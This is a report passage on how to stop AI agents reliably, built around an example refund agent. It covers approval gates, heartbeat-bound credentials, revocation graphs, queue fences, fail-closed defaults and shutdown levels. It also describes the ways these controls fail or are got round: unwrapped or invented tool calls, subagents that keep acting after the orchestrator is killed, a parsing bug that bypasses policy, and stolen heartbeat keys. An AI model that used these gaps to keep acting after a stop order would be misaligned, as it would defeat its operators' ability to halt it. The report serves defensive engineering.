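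A request to the gate typically took 53 microseconds when the gate kept its records only in memory. Restarting the gate erases those records, including which runs people canceled, so a shutdown path needs the slower version, which saves each decision to disk before responding. Requests to that version took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. It handled 124 requests a second from one client and about 12,000 from 128 clients at once, both more than the 40 a second the refund shop needs.

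Khan also tested whether the gate interferes with ordinary work. In 20 simulated shop conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. The sample is small, and because every change received immediate approval, the test did not measure how long supervisors would take.

If the gate is down, the wrapper must refuse to act. That's the right default for refunds, but it makes the gate's reliability important. Khan tested a version with three copies and killed the leader. A new leader took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused the duplicate of an action released before the crash. At full speed, about 76 of the shop's refunds would have to wait or be retried during the takeover.

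The evidence for the gate's core is unusually strong. Khan used software that checks mathematical proofs to prove that, for any number of runs and actions, the gate's decision logic never releases a rejected action, the same action twice, or anything from a canceled run. A separate program examined all of the nearly 75 million states that a small version of the system can reach and found no violation.

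These proofs are about a model of the logic, so Khan also compared the model with the actual program, and the two gave identical answers in 12 million random operations. Random testing had exposed a bug in an earlier version that could release a held action twice. The proofs don't cover the operating system, the network, the three-copy arrangement or the judgment of the person who approves a refund. The gate also can't recall a refund it has already released.

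### Keeping every action behind the gate

The gate's largest assumption is that every tool is wrapped (complete mediation), and a single unwrapped tool breaks it. The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs one is harder, particularly in a large company where several teams add tools.

Khan offers a program that searches code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls built at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. Models can also call tools that don't exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a harness passes unknown names to a general-purpose tool instead of rejecting them, those calls may bypass the gate.

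A stronger method uses the operating system. On Linux, a company can restrict a tool's process so that it can reach only the gate's network address. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. This is inconvenient, but without the restriction the failure would be dangerous and go undetected. Khan ran all five Python frameworks under such a restriction, and the gate still worked.

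Khan used further Linux controls to block channels that network restrictions miss, such as shared files. An unrestricted test tool got out through all three channels tested, while a restricted one got out through none.

If the refund shop's tool can reach only the gate, it can't reach the payment company, even after the gate has approved a refund. The shop would have to send approved refunds from somewhere else, most naturally its payment server. The agent would submit a refund, and the payment server would check with the gate before paying. The nightly job that turns database rows into payments would need the same check. Local restrictions don't affect work that the shop has handed to another provider.

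### Have the frameworks fixed it?

In January 2026, LangChain's developers fixed three related bugs that affected approvals in parallel branches. Another bug report, still open when Khan published, concerned nodes with two pending approval requests. LangGraph didn't give each request its own identity, so answering one could restart the node while the other was still waiting.

A November release seems to address that cause. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20 gives each interrupt its own identifier and adds an optional strict mode that refuses outdated answers. This should help apply a supervisor's "yes" to the right refund. The release doesn't make parallel actions wait, and the notes for the next four releases, up to November 20, list no such change.

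LangGraph still restarts a node from the beginning after a pause, and LangChain presents this as a rule for developers to work around. Khan also reported a related fault in how LangGraph saves progress. If the program crashes at the wrong moment, it may repeat a completed action on one machine and not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and volunteers and maintainers proposed three fixes.

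Khan leaves the maintainers to decide which measured behaviors are bugs and which are deliberate. The results for LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrewAI describe versions from mid-2026, and later releases may behave differently. The probes are available, so a company can run them on its own version and should rerun them after each upgrade.

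## How does a stop reach subagents and work already handed on?

Once a subagent has its instructions and its own access token, it can keep working without the orchestrator. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, tested this with five worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake killed the orchestrator, the workers made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour.

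### What the orchestrator leaves behind

Suppose the shop kills its orchestrator just after it has given each of the 8 subagents 300 complaints. At 5 payment calls a second, each subagent has a minute of work left, and together they can issue 2,400 more refunds before their 15-minute tokens expire. A simple precaution is to hand out complaints 10 at a time, so that the subagents run out of work after 80 refunds. This helps only if they can't fetch new complaints themselves.

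Work that subagents have already handed to other systems can go ahead after the orchestrator and subagents have stopped running. Refunds may be waiting in the payment server's queue. A subagent may have asked the courier company's agent to settle a claim for a damaged parcel. An outside provider may also hold a reservation, which is something set aside for the shop, such as a gift card, until a later message releases it.

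An ordinary permission check won't detect that an agent earlier in a chain of delegation has been taken over. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a chain in which a user gives a task to agent A, A gives part of it to B, and B gives part of that to C, which calls a protected tool. If an attacker takes over A, the credentials of B and C remain valid. A server that checks only C's identity and permissions will accept the call, because C's token is genuine and permits the request.

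### What cancellation promises

Agents commonly call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and give tasks to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Both protocols let the caller request a cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers ordinary calls, in which the client waits for an answer. Over the web, the client cancels a call by closing the connection it is waiting on, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing a harness therefore also cancels its open calls. But the specification only recommends that the server then stop the work, and the server may ignore a cancellation if the work is finished or can't be canceled. A card refund that has reached the payment company would usually meet one of those conditions.

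The client also gets no confirmation, and under the specification it should ignore any answer that arrives after the cancellation. If a refund goes through anyway, the harness will discard the message reporting it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets out different rules for long-running work. The server can answer a call with a task ID instead of a result, and the client uses the ID to check the task's status. Returning the ID completes the original request, so closing the connection no longer cancels the task. The client has to send a separate cancellation request that names the task. The server must acknowledge this request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may stay in the "working" state after the acknowledgment and later finish as "completed".

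*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains why the server returns only an acknowledgment when a client cancels a task. In an earlier version, the server returned the task's current state, but this usually would have given the client no new information because a separate worker often decides whether and when to honor a cancellation. The bare acknowledgment is less misleading, but a hurried operator could still mistake it for a stop. The specification also lets the client delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. During a shutdown, the shop should instead keep checking the task's status until it reaches a final state.

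To do that, it needs the task IDs. The current version has no request for listing tasks, because MCP no longer has sessions and a server often can't tell which tasks belong to which client. If the IDs were only in the orchestrator's memory, killing the orchestrator would leave the shop unable to cancel its tasks or check on them. The specification recommends saving the IDs to durable storage, and for a shutdown that storage should be outside the agent. Servers may also delete expired tasks and then return "not found" for them, so that response doesn't mean that no refund went out.

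A2A lets agents from different vendors work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This protects trade secrets, but the shop can't see whether the courier's agent has passed the claim on to someone else. The courier's agent can reject a cancellation with an error if the task is "not in a cancelable state". Zhu and Wang point out that if it accepts, it only has to attempt the cancellation.

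An A2A response can be more misleading than MCP's acknowledgment, because the status may read "canceled". Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for one A2A product, says this status acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for canceling A2A tasks on its service, says developers should expect no more updates on a task if the agent supports cancellation. When the updates stop, an operator may conclude that the work has stopped too.

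No protocol could guarantee much more, since a remote system may already have done something it can't undo. If that system ignores the stop request, something else has to refuse the work.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake's solution makes a subagent's credential useless unless its parent keeps sending heartbeats. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current 10-second period with a private key reserved for this purpose and sends the result to its subagents. When a subagent calls a service, the service sends it a random number, and the subagent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.

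The service then checks that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old and that the parent signed it. It also checks that the subagent's credential belongs to that parent and that the subagent signed the random number. These checks require only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the service doesn't have to contact the issuer or receive a stop message. Once the parent stops signing, the last heartbeat grows too old and the service refuses every call that relies on it.

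The maximum stopping time is the age limit plus one heartbeat interval plus any clock error. At the recommended setting with accurate clocks, that is 30 seconds plus 10 seconds, or 40 seconds. The extra interval is added because age is counted in whole periods, so a heartbeat signed at the start of one period stays valid until the end of the third period after it, 40 seconds later. If the service's clock runs 15 seconds slow, the maximum rises to 55 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds at the recommended setting.

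The 90-fold improvement Deochake describes is relative to tokens that last an hour. Compared with the shop's 15-minute tokens, the improvement is about 22-fold. At 40 calls a second, the agent could still make 1,600 payment calls in 40 seconds, compared with 80 before the shop's 2-second revocation message arrives. A shorter heartbeat interval would reduce that number. With one heartbeat a second, a test agent lost access after 4.7 seconds, which would allow about 190 refunds. However, short intervals also cause more needless stops when heartbeats get lost.

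In the largest test with live agents, Deochake built a hierarchy of 49 agents, with one root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 subworkers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 other agents lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second maximum that the setting allowed. The subworkers lost access as quickly as the coordinators.

A service can achieve this only if it checks the heartbeats at every level up to the root. Otherwise, a coordinator that was still running could keep signing heartbeats for its own workers. Deochake notes that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy, but the published checking procedure covers only the direct parent. A company using it would have to add checks for the other levels.

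In a version of the opening five-worker test with heartbeats, the workers made 48 more calls in 12 seconds after the orchestrator died, and then none. In another test, Deochake told a worker to ignore all authentication errors. It tried 10 more calls after its access had ended, and the service refused every one, so the design works even when an agent doesn't cooperate. The experiments used a sandbox and one older model, but the refusals depend on signatures and clocks, so a more capable model shouldn't change the result unless it gets a key.

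The main weakness is theft of the parent's heartbeat key. A thief can use it to sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the shop has destroyed the orchestrator. The shop must then tell every service to stop trusting the key, which requires the network connection that the design was meant to do without. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that signs heartbeats but never reveals the key. Someone who steals a subagent's key loses access when the subagent does, because both need fresh heartbeats from the parent.

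Secure hardware doesn't help if the shop fails to stop the orchestrator properly. An agent framework can report a cancellation while one of its threads keeps running, and if that thread signs the heartbeats, the subagents keep their access. It would be safer to have a separate service sign the heartbeats, so that an operator can stop them without relying on the orchestrator.

Deochake suggests that tokens could last 24 hours, since the heartbeat now determines when access ends. But if a service fails to check the heartbeat, a 24-hour token carries the same risk as Microsoft's 28-hour tokens. The shop should keep its 15-minute tokens at least until it has tested every service.

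### Subagents with more than one sponsor

Deochake's hierarchy gives every agent a single parent, but companies may want to share agents. Suppose one of the shop's 8 subagents also arranges exchanges for a separate exchange agent, so it has two parents. If the shop stops the refund orchestrator and everything below it, customers waiting for exchanges will be stuck. If it leaves the shared subagent running, some refunds may continue.

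Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, offer a rule for such cases. They draw each delegation as a link from a sponsor to an agent. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of links leads to it from a root, which is a starting point that everyone trusts. When a company withdraws a link, the agents that should lose authority are those that a chain reached before the withdrawal and that no chain reaches afterward:

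*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here *G* is the whole network of links, *e* is the withdrawn link, reach(*G*) is the set of agents with a chain from a root, and the backslash means "without".

Suppose a root sponsors A and B, both of them sponsor C, and C sponsors D. C and D should keep their authority if A withdraws its link to C, because they still have a chain to the root through B. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn link would wrongly stop both.

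A stop can also miss an agent when a chain crosses from one company to another. Suppose A is C's only sponsor, and D belongs to a different company. Withdrawing A's link to C should now stop both C and D, but if A's company searches only its own records, it will stop C and miss D. In the shop's case, D could be the courier's agent, still settling a claim that the refund agent should never have made.

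Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, each 20 times, and recorded who delegated to whom. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent with several sponsors. They then withdrew links in the recorded runs and compared rules for deciding which agents to stop. In the 320 withdrawals where the agent had another valid sponsor, VERA always kept it working, while cutting off everything below the link always stopped it. In all 880 cases where agents at another company should have lost authority, a search limited to one company missed them.

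These results follow almost directly from the definitions. The repeated runs were identical by design, so the 320 withdrawals probably represent about 16 different situations. The recordings show that software can apply the rule to real framework data, but they don't show how often companies share agents. Liu and colleagues examined 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications and found that 31 contained a step with more than one predecessor. This is only indirect evidence of sharing, because a step that follows two others doesn't necessarily get its permissions from both.

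During an incident, a company is likely to withdraw many links at once, which can go wrong even if the software handles single links correctly. Suppose the shop withdraws both sponsors' links to the shared subagent. If the software considers each withdrawal separately, the subagent still has the other sponsor in each check, so the software leaves it running. The software has to remove both links before checking which agents still have a chain. In tests on random networks, considering withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

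Another company can check the result without trusting the shop. The sponsor's company signs each link, and the receiving agent's company signs a complete list of the links the agent has accepted. If someone leaves out a sponsor to make an agent look cut off, the proof won't match the signed list. VERA's checker rejected all 260 proofs with missing links and all 500 withdrawals signed by the wrong party. The check took about 46 milliseconds in a network of 200 agents, and a service runs it once per withdrawal, not at every call.

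VERA determines which agents should lose authority but relies on other software to notify them, so it has no stopping time of its own. It also assumes that one sponsor is enough to authorize an agent, so a company that requires two approvals for every agent would need a different rule.

For the shop, the effect of withdrawing the refund orchestrator's link depends on which rights the exchange agent gave the shared subagent. If it gave only the right to send return labels, the withdrawal ends the subagent's refunds and doesn't affect its exchanges. If it also gave the right to refund price differences, the subagent could keep issuing refunds under that permission, with the same misreading of the returns policy. VERA protects an agent from losing authority because of its sponsor's problem, but in this second case the subagent itself is faulty, so the shop should withdraw every link that carries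 a right to issue refunds, in a single batch.

Khan and Syed's model allows more flexible restrictions. When something goes wrong with an agent, the model reassesses only the branches of work that depend on that agent, and it can reduce a subagent's permissions instead of removing them all. It can also apply restrictions upward. For example, if a subagent reads a complaint that contains hidden instructions, the model can restrict related work by the subagent's orchestrator. The model relies on a person or another system to detect the problem, and Khan and Syed support it with worked examples rather than experiments.

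### Retiring a permission at its root

Neither heartbeats nor VERA can show the operator that nothing is left in a queue or on its way to another system. Zhu and Wang's protocol addresses this. It aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence, where a permission and everything derived from it can no longer cause a new effect.

In the paper's example of a queued message that takes effect after a successful shutdown, a shared remote worker serves two roots, A and B. Work done under A's permission has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. A's operator cancels the task and gets a successful response, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a real effect. In the shop, this would be the gift card going out after the screen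 shows that the agent has stopped.

Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop B's work. Leaving the worker alone could let it continue A's business on the strength of B's permission. The protocol therefore has to find the work that belongs to A wherever it has gone:

1. A central ledger retires the permission by raising its version number. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on anything under the old number. The ledger also freezes a list of every system, queue and channel that the permission could reach.
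2. The software identifies all outstanding work that uses the retired permission. Such work must end unless it also has a valid permission from elsewhere, in which case it can switch in a single recorded step. The switch can't change or widen the remaining work.
3. Every receiving system installs a fence that refuses the old number. If a system accepted something under the old number before its fence was in place, it issues a signed receipt.
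4. The systems account for messages in transit. Each handoff has a unique ID and must end in acceptance, refusal or expiry. Without this step, two systems could both report empty queues while a message was on its way from one to the other.
5. Each system signs a report, and a separate program checks the reports and gives a verdict.

The program's verdict can be "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown". "Not stopped" means the program has found something still open, such as an unfinished job. "Unknown" means evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as a stop, however long the operator waits.

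The tests show that most of the protection comes from the fences. Zhu and Wang had a worker process schedule an effect and confirm that it had done so. They then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the effect.

| What the operator did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the permission at its root, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
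| Retired the permission and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process that had opened the ledger before the stop | 1 | Refused |

Because the order of events was fixed, the seven runs isolate what the fence adds. They weren't meant to estimate a failure rate, and are far too few for that. Retiring the permission stops new authority from being created, but work that already has authority continues until it reaches a fence. In two other runs, a system had no fence or provided no information, and the program correctly returned "cannot tell".

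Zhu and Wang also prove that the verdict "stopped" is never wrong if nine assumptions hold. The hardest to satisfy is probably that the frozen list is complete. This is the complete mediation requirement again, applied to every company that handles the work. If the shop forgets to list the nightly job that turns database rows into payments, the proof doesn't cover that job.

"Stopped" also means less than an operator might expect, because a system may still complete effects it accepted before its fence was in place. If the shop installed its fence at the entrance to the refund queue and never checked permission again, the operator could see "stopped" while the server was still paying the queued refunds. A fence after the queue avoids this. Wherever the fence is, the receipts give staff a list of refunds to investigate.

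Old permissions can also come back later. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is offline when the operator revokes its ancestor's permission and later presents a stored copy of its own permission. Restoring an old version of an agent can cause the same problem by reviving its old identity. The shop's developers might well restore one if they blamed a recent update for the wrong refunds. Zhu and Wang propose giving every restored copy a new identity and checking an agent's whole ancestry whenever it tries to act.

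### What outside providers have to support

Some systems can't provide the evidence needed for a "stopped" verdict. If a provider offers no fence, no reliable way to check what is still open and no expiry date, a finished job can look exactly like one that will act tomorrow. Zhu and Wang show that no protocol can tell the two apart using the same information.

They list what each kind of system would have to provide. For a long-running MCP task, the shop would need the task's final state, an account of anything it had handed on, and a fence at the system where the task takes effect. An A2A agent would also have to report any tasks it had given other agents. A queue would need a fence at its entrance, a message log without gaps, and an outcome for every message it had accepted. A standard cancellation response provides only a small part of this.

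The payment company is unlikely to change its systems for one shop, but the shop can install the fence in its own payment server. It can't install one for the courier's agent, which runs on the courier's machines and may already have acted. As long as the courier offers only a "canceled" status, the right verdict on that claim is "cannot tell".

### The designs compared on the refund agent

The calls in this table are those that the shop's payment server would still accept after the stop order, at the agent's full speed.

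| | Heartbeats | VERA | Root-scoped quiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until new calls fail | Up to 40 seconds, plus clock error | 2 seconds, if the shop's revocation message carries the withdrawal | 2 seconds, if the order to install the fence travels as fast |
| Calls accepted in that time | 1,600 | 80 | 80 |
| Refunds already in the queue | Still go out unless the server checks again | Still go out unless the server checks again | Refused, if the fence is after the queue |
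| Shared subagent's exchanges | Stop, unless it has a second credential from the exchange agent | Continue | Continue, after a switch to the exchange agent's permission |
| What outside providers must do | Check a heartbeat at every call | Sign the links they accept and act on withdrawals | Install fences, report open work and issue receipts |
| Tested on | Live agents in a sandbox | Recorded framework runs | Simulated effects on one machine |

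Heartbeats are the slowest option when everything works, but they are the only one of these designs that still stops the agent if no message gets through. They also work well with the 25-use permissions. At full speed, the agent runs out of uses long before its heartbeat expires, but if it makes fewer than 5 calls a second in total, the heartbeat stops it first.

VERA is worth the effort only if the shop shares subagents. With 8 subagents that work only for the orchestrator, withdrawing everything below it has the same result. The full quiescence protocol would also add a lot of complexity for one shop, and makes more sense for a company whose agents pass work among many providers.

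All three designs exist only as prototypes. Connecting Deochake's open-source code to each of three styles of agent framework took 14 to 18 lines of code, but Deochake hasn't tested it across real data centers. VERA is a Python program that has run only on controlled workflows. Zhu and Wang's software made no network requests and moved no money, so nobody has measured how long it would take to collect reports from real providers.

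The shop can still use the most valuable parts now. It can put a version number on the refund agent's permission and have the payment server compare that number with the current one just before sending each refund. It can also replace the single "stopped" message on the operator's screen with the three verdicts. The screen would show "stopped" only after the payment server had confirmed the new number, every refund already on its way had succeeded or failed, and every saved task had reached a final state with nothing left running. If the courier's agent hadn't responded, the screen would show "cannot tell" and the name of the person to call at the courier company.

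## What should happen when contact is lost, and what state is safe?

When the courier's agent doesn't respond, the shop's operator can make a phone call before drawing a conclusion. A gate that gets no response from the service it consults has to decide immediately, because the next refund is already waiting. It must either refuse the refund (fail closed) or let it through (fail open).

### When silence causes the trip

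Process plants use hardware that trips when it loses power or a signal. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a power failure releases a compressed spring that closes a shutdown valve. Similarly, a transmitter that detects an internal fault can send a reading outside its valid range, so that the logic can identify it as invalid. If engineers can't build a device this way, they have to add backups, such as batteries or a second communication link.

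The EU's Machinery Regulation applies the same idea to remote control. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a set time, so a broken radio link stops the machine.

Computer security has a similar rule, that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, traces it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They reasoned that an error in a list of permitted actions usually makes the system refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while an error in a list of forbidden actions makes it allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed. For example, a renamed refund tool gets past a gate that blocks forbidden names, but a gate that allows only listed names would refuse it until someone updated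 the list.

For an agent, this means permission has to expire unless something renews it, as with the 25-use permissions and heartbeats. A gate also has to refuse calls when it can't reach its policy service, the program that decides whether the company's rules allow a call. He and Yu's broker treats a permission as revoked if it can't reach the revocation service. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a revoked agent working by cutting the broker's connection.

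*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested this behavior in Oathpost, a product that checks agents' tool calls. Shaw crashed its database, its cache and the policy service while test programs kept sending calls. Of the 17,810 calls, none from a role set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission. Shaw built the product and ran everything on one laptop, so the result shows the design can work but not how it would perform in a large company.

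Failing closed protects against a missing answer but not against a wrong one. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway in which a language model rates every tool call. The gateway refuses a call if the model is unavailable, but if the model confidently returns a wrong rating, the gateway has to rely on its other checks.

### The price of refusing

When a gate fails closed, an outage in the safety layer becomes an outage for the business. In *Governed MCP*, losing the rating model blocks every tool call on the system until the model recovers. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, also chooses refusal but warns that refusing may cause failures when work is urgent.

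This can also happen while the service is running. Oathpost's client waits 2 seconds for a decision, and a policy service that is already handling 64 requests rejects the next one. Both look like an outage to the agent. In Shaw's load tests, the service could typically handle 58.5 decisions a second for one customer without long delays, but only 19.4 in the slowest of five repetitions. The refund agent needs 40 at full speed, so when the service is that slow, the gate could refuse legitimate refunds because it is busy.

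Massacci questions the assumption that refusal is safe. It's safe when people only want information, because a failed request leaves them with whatever they had before. When software controls physical things, refusal can leave nobody in control. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack on a heating system's internet connection cut the system off from its control server. It kept rebooting to try to restore contact until the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before manual disconnection and a firewall solved the problem. Massacci also cites the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which the pilots couldn't override software that was acting on faulty sensor data.

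A late refund is much less serious, so failing closed is a reasonable default for the shop's payments. But it could also lock out the supervisor. If the supervisor's stop button uses the same sign-in service as the agents, an outage of that service would disable the button too. The button therefore has to work even when the system is refusing all other requests.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots controlled by language models. Its gate blocks ordinary actions whenever a check fails, but a separate policy can authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. The refund agent's equivalents would be putting a case on hold and passing it to a clerk.

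### Systems that let calls through

Oathpost lets calls through by default when its policy service doesn't respond, and records that they ran without a decision. Its documentation recommends failing closed for every role whose rules the company enforces, but somebody has to change the setting.

An agent can also trigger this default by accident. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, ran 1,360 generated test cases through Oathpost's four ways of intercepting calls, and five cases exposed a bug in the method for coding agents. When a call contained an integer of about 9 quadrillion or more, the software never queried the policy service. Sessions set to fail closed refused the call, but those set to fail open didn't stop it, and the only sign of the failure was an increase in a counter of missing records. If the shop's gate had the same bug and its agent sent 17-digit order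 numbers as integers, every refund would bypass the policy.

Failing open can be sensible for software that only observes or advises, such as Munirathinam's Kubernetes checker. The login version of the same signal can never block a login. But an agent that follows Munirathinam's standard must treat an unreadable notice as an order to stay out. The project therefore fails open where a fault could disable a server, and closed where a fault would only make one agent withdraw. NovaFabric, which Shaw describes, records what agents do and drops any records it can't deliver, so that recording never delays an agent. Problems arise when a company starts using an observer like this to block actions but still lets it fail open.

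### Between refusing and allowing

A grace period lets the gate keep working for a while after it loses contact. A stop order issued during that time may not arrive, so the grace period adds to the stopping time. At full speed, the gate could release 2,400 refunds in a one-minute grace period. The shop could limit the amount of money instead of the time. If the gate may release at most 50 refunds of up to $40 each while it is out of contact, the shop can lose no more than $2,000, however long the outage lasts.

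The gate needs a local copy of the policy to decide anything during a grace period. The copy can contain a rule that the agent may issue refunds of up to $40, but it won't include the fact that someone revoked the agent's permission a minute ago. The copy therefore needs an expiry time, and the gate needs a stop switch that works without the network.

The gate also needs its own saved counts. When Oathpost loses the cache that holds its counters, it treats them as zero, except for enforced roles set to fail closed. Limits on the number of calls then stop working. If the shop's gate did the same, an agent that had already made 199 wrong refunds could make another 200 before the gate tripped.

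The best default also depends on what the agent is trying to do. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that blocks one class of tools when it can't reach its signing service but lets another class run and records the gap afterward. The shop could use three classes:

| Action | Example | What the gate does without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an order | Allows it for 15 minutes under the local policy |
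| Reversible writing | Mark a case as "waiting" | Allows it for one minute and saves the old value |
| Irreversible writing | Send a refund or an e-mail | Refuses it and holds the request for review |

Someone has to sort the tools into these classes by their effects, because the tools' names can mislead. Writing a row to the orders database looks reversible, but the nightly job may turn that row into a payment. Reading data is riskier if the agent can also send it outside the company.

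### What is safe for a half-finished refund?

Refusing new refunds doesn't settle what to do with those already in progress. Stopping everything at once isn't always safest in a plant either. According to Lundteigen, some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could make it run out of control. Nuclear plants have to keep their cooling water flowing.

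Suppose a supervisor has approved a $400 refund for a camera, but the shop hasn't yet recorded it in its accounts. The payment server may or may not have sent the money by the time the stop order arrives.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them, and the table applies them to the camera refund.

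| Category | On a machine | On the camera refund | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Refuse every further step, including the booking | The money is gone but the accounts don't show it |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Refuse new payments, find out what happened to this one, update the accounts, then withdraw access | The finishing steps take too long |
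| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Put the refund on hold and leave the agent's access in place | A fault releases the refund |

Category 2 resembles the pause button in an agent framework. It's convenient for a planned interruption, such as an update to the returns policy, but it depends on the agent staying paused. The Machinery Regulation requires monitoring for this kind of stop. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the emergency-stop standard, lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so pausing an agent doesn't qualify under that rule.

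The shop can use category 0 for the agent and category 1 for the payment server. The agent has nothing to finish, so it can lose all its access immediately. The payment server needs a few more seconds so the shop can find out what happens to the 8 or so refunds already on their way to the payment company. The shop could limit this wait to 10 seconds, then give staff a list of any refunds whose outcome is still unclear.

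A controlled stop mustn't start any new payments, which rules out LangGraph's graceful shutdown when the refunds themselves are the problem.

### Cleaning up without the agent

A cleanup program can resolve the camera refund by checking how far it got. If the payment server never sent it, the program cancels the approval. If the payment company accepted it, the program records the $400 and marks the refund for review. If the refund's status is unknown, the program queries the payment company and leaves the case open until it gets an answer.

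The program can't use the gate's log of approvals to tell which payments were completed. In Shaw's main fault tests, 287 requests got no answer even though the log contained a decision for them. The program therefore has to check the payment company's records.

To find the right payment, it needs the unique identifier that the payment server attached to the refund. The same identifier also prevents duplicates. When Oathpost's client retries a call, it reuses the call's identifier, and the service returns any decision it has already recorded instead of making a new one. The shop's accounts need the same protection, so that a cleanup program that crashes and restarts doesn't book the same $400 twice.

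The program should look up the payment rather than resend it. Reusing the same identifier normally prevents a double payment, but if the refund had never gone out, resending it would pay a customer whose claim might be wrong.

If the shop has already paid a wrong refund, it can't delete the payment. It needs a compensating transaction, a new transaction that offsets the old one. The shop keeps the $400 payment in its accounts, adds an entry for the $400 the customer owes, and asks the customer to pay it back. This is weaker than undoing the refund, because the customer may refuse. Asking for the money can also be wrong, as it would be for customers who claimed refunds on a recalled kettle, so a person should approve each request. Each request also needs an identifier based on the original refund's, so that two clerks can't ask the same customer for the money twice.

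The stopped agent shouldn't do any of this work. It misread the returns policy, so it may also misjudge which refunds to reverse, and letting it try would require restoring the access the shop just revoked. Its process may also no longer exist. The payment server should therefore save each refund's identifier, amount and progress before every step, so that the cleanup program doesn't need the agent's memory. The program should have its own credential that lets it read payment records, cancel approvals and update the accounts, but not send money.

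The Machinery Regulation requires that an emergency stop, where necessary, trigger certain "safeguard movements" or allow someone to trigger them. An agent's cleanup steps serve the same purpose and also have to be planned before the emergency.

### From one tool to all agents

The most severe of Lundteigen's offshore shutdown levels is for abandoning the platform. It makes the crew gather and prepare to evacuate, and it triggers every level below it, down to the process shutdown. A company could arrange its agents' shutdown the same way.

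| Level | What stops | Who or what triggers it | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One tool | The refund agent's payments | The counter, at 200 wrong refunds | The agent's order lookups and replies |
| 2. One agent | The orchestrator, all 8 subagents, their tokens and scheduled jobs | The supervisor, or a program if the agent tries to pay another way | Other agents |
| 3. A group | Every agent that uses the returns policy | The duty manager | Agents with unrelated work |
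| 4. All agents | Every agent and the model gateway | A named executive or a deputy | Clerks and ordinary software |

Each level should also trigger all the levels below it, because a broad measure can miss something that a narrow one catches. For instance, closing the model gateway at level 4 doesn't stop refund calls in replies the subagents have already received, but the payment block at level 1 does.

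The stop order should go directly to every level. If it had to pass one level at a time from level 4 to level 1, with a 2-second delay at each step, it would take 6 seconds to reach the payment block. The agent could make 240 more calls in that time, compared with 80 if the order went there directly.

When machines work together, stopping one may not be enough. The Machinery Regulation requires their stop controls to be able to stop related equipment too, if leaving it running would be dangerous. For the shop, a level 2 stop should therefore include a cancellation request to the courier's agent, even though the shop can't force the agent to comply.

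Settling the levels in advance matters more than exactly what they are, because a supervisor with a runaway agent has no time to work out which other agents use the same returns policy. Official guidance may eventually help. According to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the US in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

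### Keeping the shop open

McEachran argues that companies need a plan for an AI shutdown. A government order or an outage at the model's supplier could stop the shop's refund agent without warning.

Clerks are the obvious substitute for the agent, but they are much slower. A clerk who approves three refunds in two minutes can handle 90 an hour. If the shop has 400 refunds queued when it stops the agent, one clerk would need almost four and a half hours to process them. The shop therefore has to decide which refunds to handle first, such as small ones with a recorded return.

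The clerks also need a way to pay refunds that doesn't depend on the agent's permissions or its policy service. If they normally only approve what the agent proposes, they should occasionally issue refunds themselves so they remember how. A working manual process also makes it easier to keep the agent off until someone understands what went wrong, because otherwise the staff will be under pressure to turn the agent back on as soon as customers complain.

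### Clearing the trip

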